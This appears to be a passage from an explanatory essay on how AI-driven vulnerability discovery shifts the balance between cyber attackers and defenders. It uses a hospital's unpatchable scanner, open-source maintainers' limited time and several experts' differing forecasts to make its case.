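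Small companies are attacked too. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that at least one in five cyber incidents in 2025 hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees. Murphy and Stone add that catching up with today's best defenders won't be enough, because attackers will be faster by then. They expect many companies to invest only after an attack has done serious damage. In a hospital, much of that damage would fall on patients, who have no say in the budget.

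The hospital can't improve its first four answers for the scanner, so it has to concentrate on the barrier, and none of that work requires a good AI model. It can put a firewall in front of the control computer that lets the scanner send images to one archive server and blocks all other traffic. It should then list the routes an intruder could still use, which might include the archive server, a USB stick, or the line that the scanner's maker uses for remote maintenance. The hospital can stop the archive server from opening connections to the scanner, block the USB ports, and unplug the maintenance line when the maker isn't using it. To test the result, somebody can plug a laptop into the network on a ward and try to reach the scanner.

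The hospital also has hundreds of ordinary computers that it can update, but updating them is becoming more work. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that major technology providers now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Each flaw that a browser maker finds before attackers do is another fix the hospital has to install. A reader commenting on Schneier's essay about instant software points out that fields with strict safety rules can't install a fix as soon as it is ready. Those rules make sense because an untested update to a medical device can also hurt someone.

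**The library's maintainers** know their code and can change any line of it, so two of the advantages look strong, but they lack time. A maintainer with five spare hours a week who needs two hours for each security report can deal with about ten a month. The maintainer of rclone received more than 40 in one month. False reports make this worse, and Fort blames them for the end of curl's rewards for bug reports. Although these maintainers are short of time, Anthropic's announcement included $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations, compared with up to $100 million in credits for its model.

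Like the maintainer of cohttp, the library's maintainers can't make anyone install a fix, but they should at least release each fix the day it becomes public. They can also remove features that few people use, which leaves less code to search, review and repair. Any other protection has to come from the programs that contain the library, which could run it in a sandbox, as Firefox does with some of its libraries.

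### Why experts disagree about the overall balance

Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, expect AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. They surveyed existing uses of AI and found that attackers were using it to deceive people on a large scale, though most AI attacks on software were still confined to research. Defenders were using it to detect threats, but hardly at all to sort and repair vulnerabilities. They thought AI could eventually help defenders more than attackers, and proposed, among other measures, giving defenders early access to new models.

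The following year was a partial test of this prediction. Project Glasswing gave some defenders early access, and they found thousands of flaws, but repairs to open-source software fell far behind. AI attacks on real software also became common enough for the NCSC to warn about them. Both developments fit the prediction, because slow repairs held defenders back while attackers were catching up.

The National Academies' experts also expect attackers to gain first. They think AI could give defenders a fundamentally stronger position in the long run if governments and companies keep investing and coordinate their work. In their view, restricting access to advanced models or exporting fewer AI chips may buy time but probably won't work for long. GLM-5.3 followed Mythos Preview by five months, which supports their view on restricting access.

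In *Tipping the Scales*, Caleb Withers (2025) of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that the balance between attackers and defenders isn't predetermined. One concern is that the most capable AI takes a lot of computing power to run, so defenders may be unable to afford it for everything they have to protect, while an attacker can spend the same money on one target. Attackers can also tolerate unreliable AI better. But governments can influence the outcome, for example by funding defensive research and clarifying when AI developers are liable for harm.

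Withers's point about cost depends on whether defenders can share the bill. Suppose that a thorough search with the best model costs $1,000 per program and a company runs 5,000 programs. Searching them all would cost $5 million, while an attacker could choose one and pay $1,000. But if 1,000 companies run the same programs and split the cost, each pays $5,000. Sharing works for widely used software such as Linux, whose maintainers can fix a flaw for everyone, but not for a program that one company wrote for itself or one whose maker has gone out of business.

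Schneier makes a similar distinction between new and old software. He expects developers to find and fix flaws in new programs while writing them, which favours the defender. These programs include "instant software", which an AI writes for one user and which attackers usually can't get a copy of. Old software is much harder to protect, especially in cars, cameras and power stations, because it often has no security team and sometimes nobody can patch it. For such systems he suggests using AI to inspect incoming data and block attacks before they reach the program, and the hospital could do little more than that.

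Much of the disagreement arises because the writers have different defenders in mind. Nyffenegger's advice is for people who can run a model on their own code and fix what it finds. Murphy and Stone write about organisations that can't or don't do this. All three could agree that AI helps browser makers and endangers hospitals. Guo and colleagues and the National Academies describe defenders as a whole, a group that includes many more hospitals than browser makers.

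Withers worries that the best models will cost too much to use everywhere, while Fort thinks that running cheap models on all the code will find more flaws than running one brilliant model only on the parts guessed to contain them. The evidence is mixed. In Echo's comparison, the cheapest model found issues that the most expensive one missed, but Kimi K3 failed completely at writing the exploits that stronger models could write. A maker can test this on its own program by having an expensive model search a random tenth of the files that cheap models have already covered. If it finds 12 new flaws there, the cheap search has probably missed about 120 in the whole program that an attacker with a better model could find.
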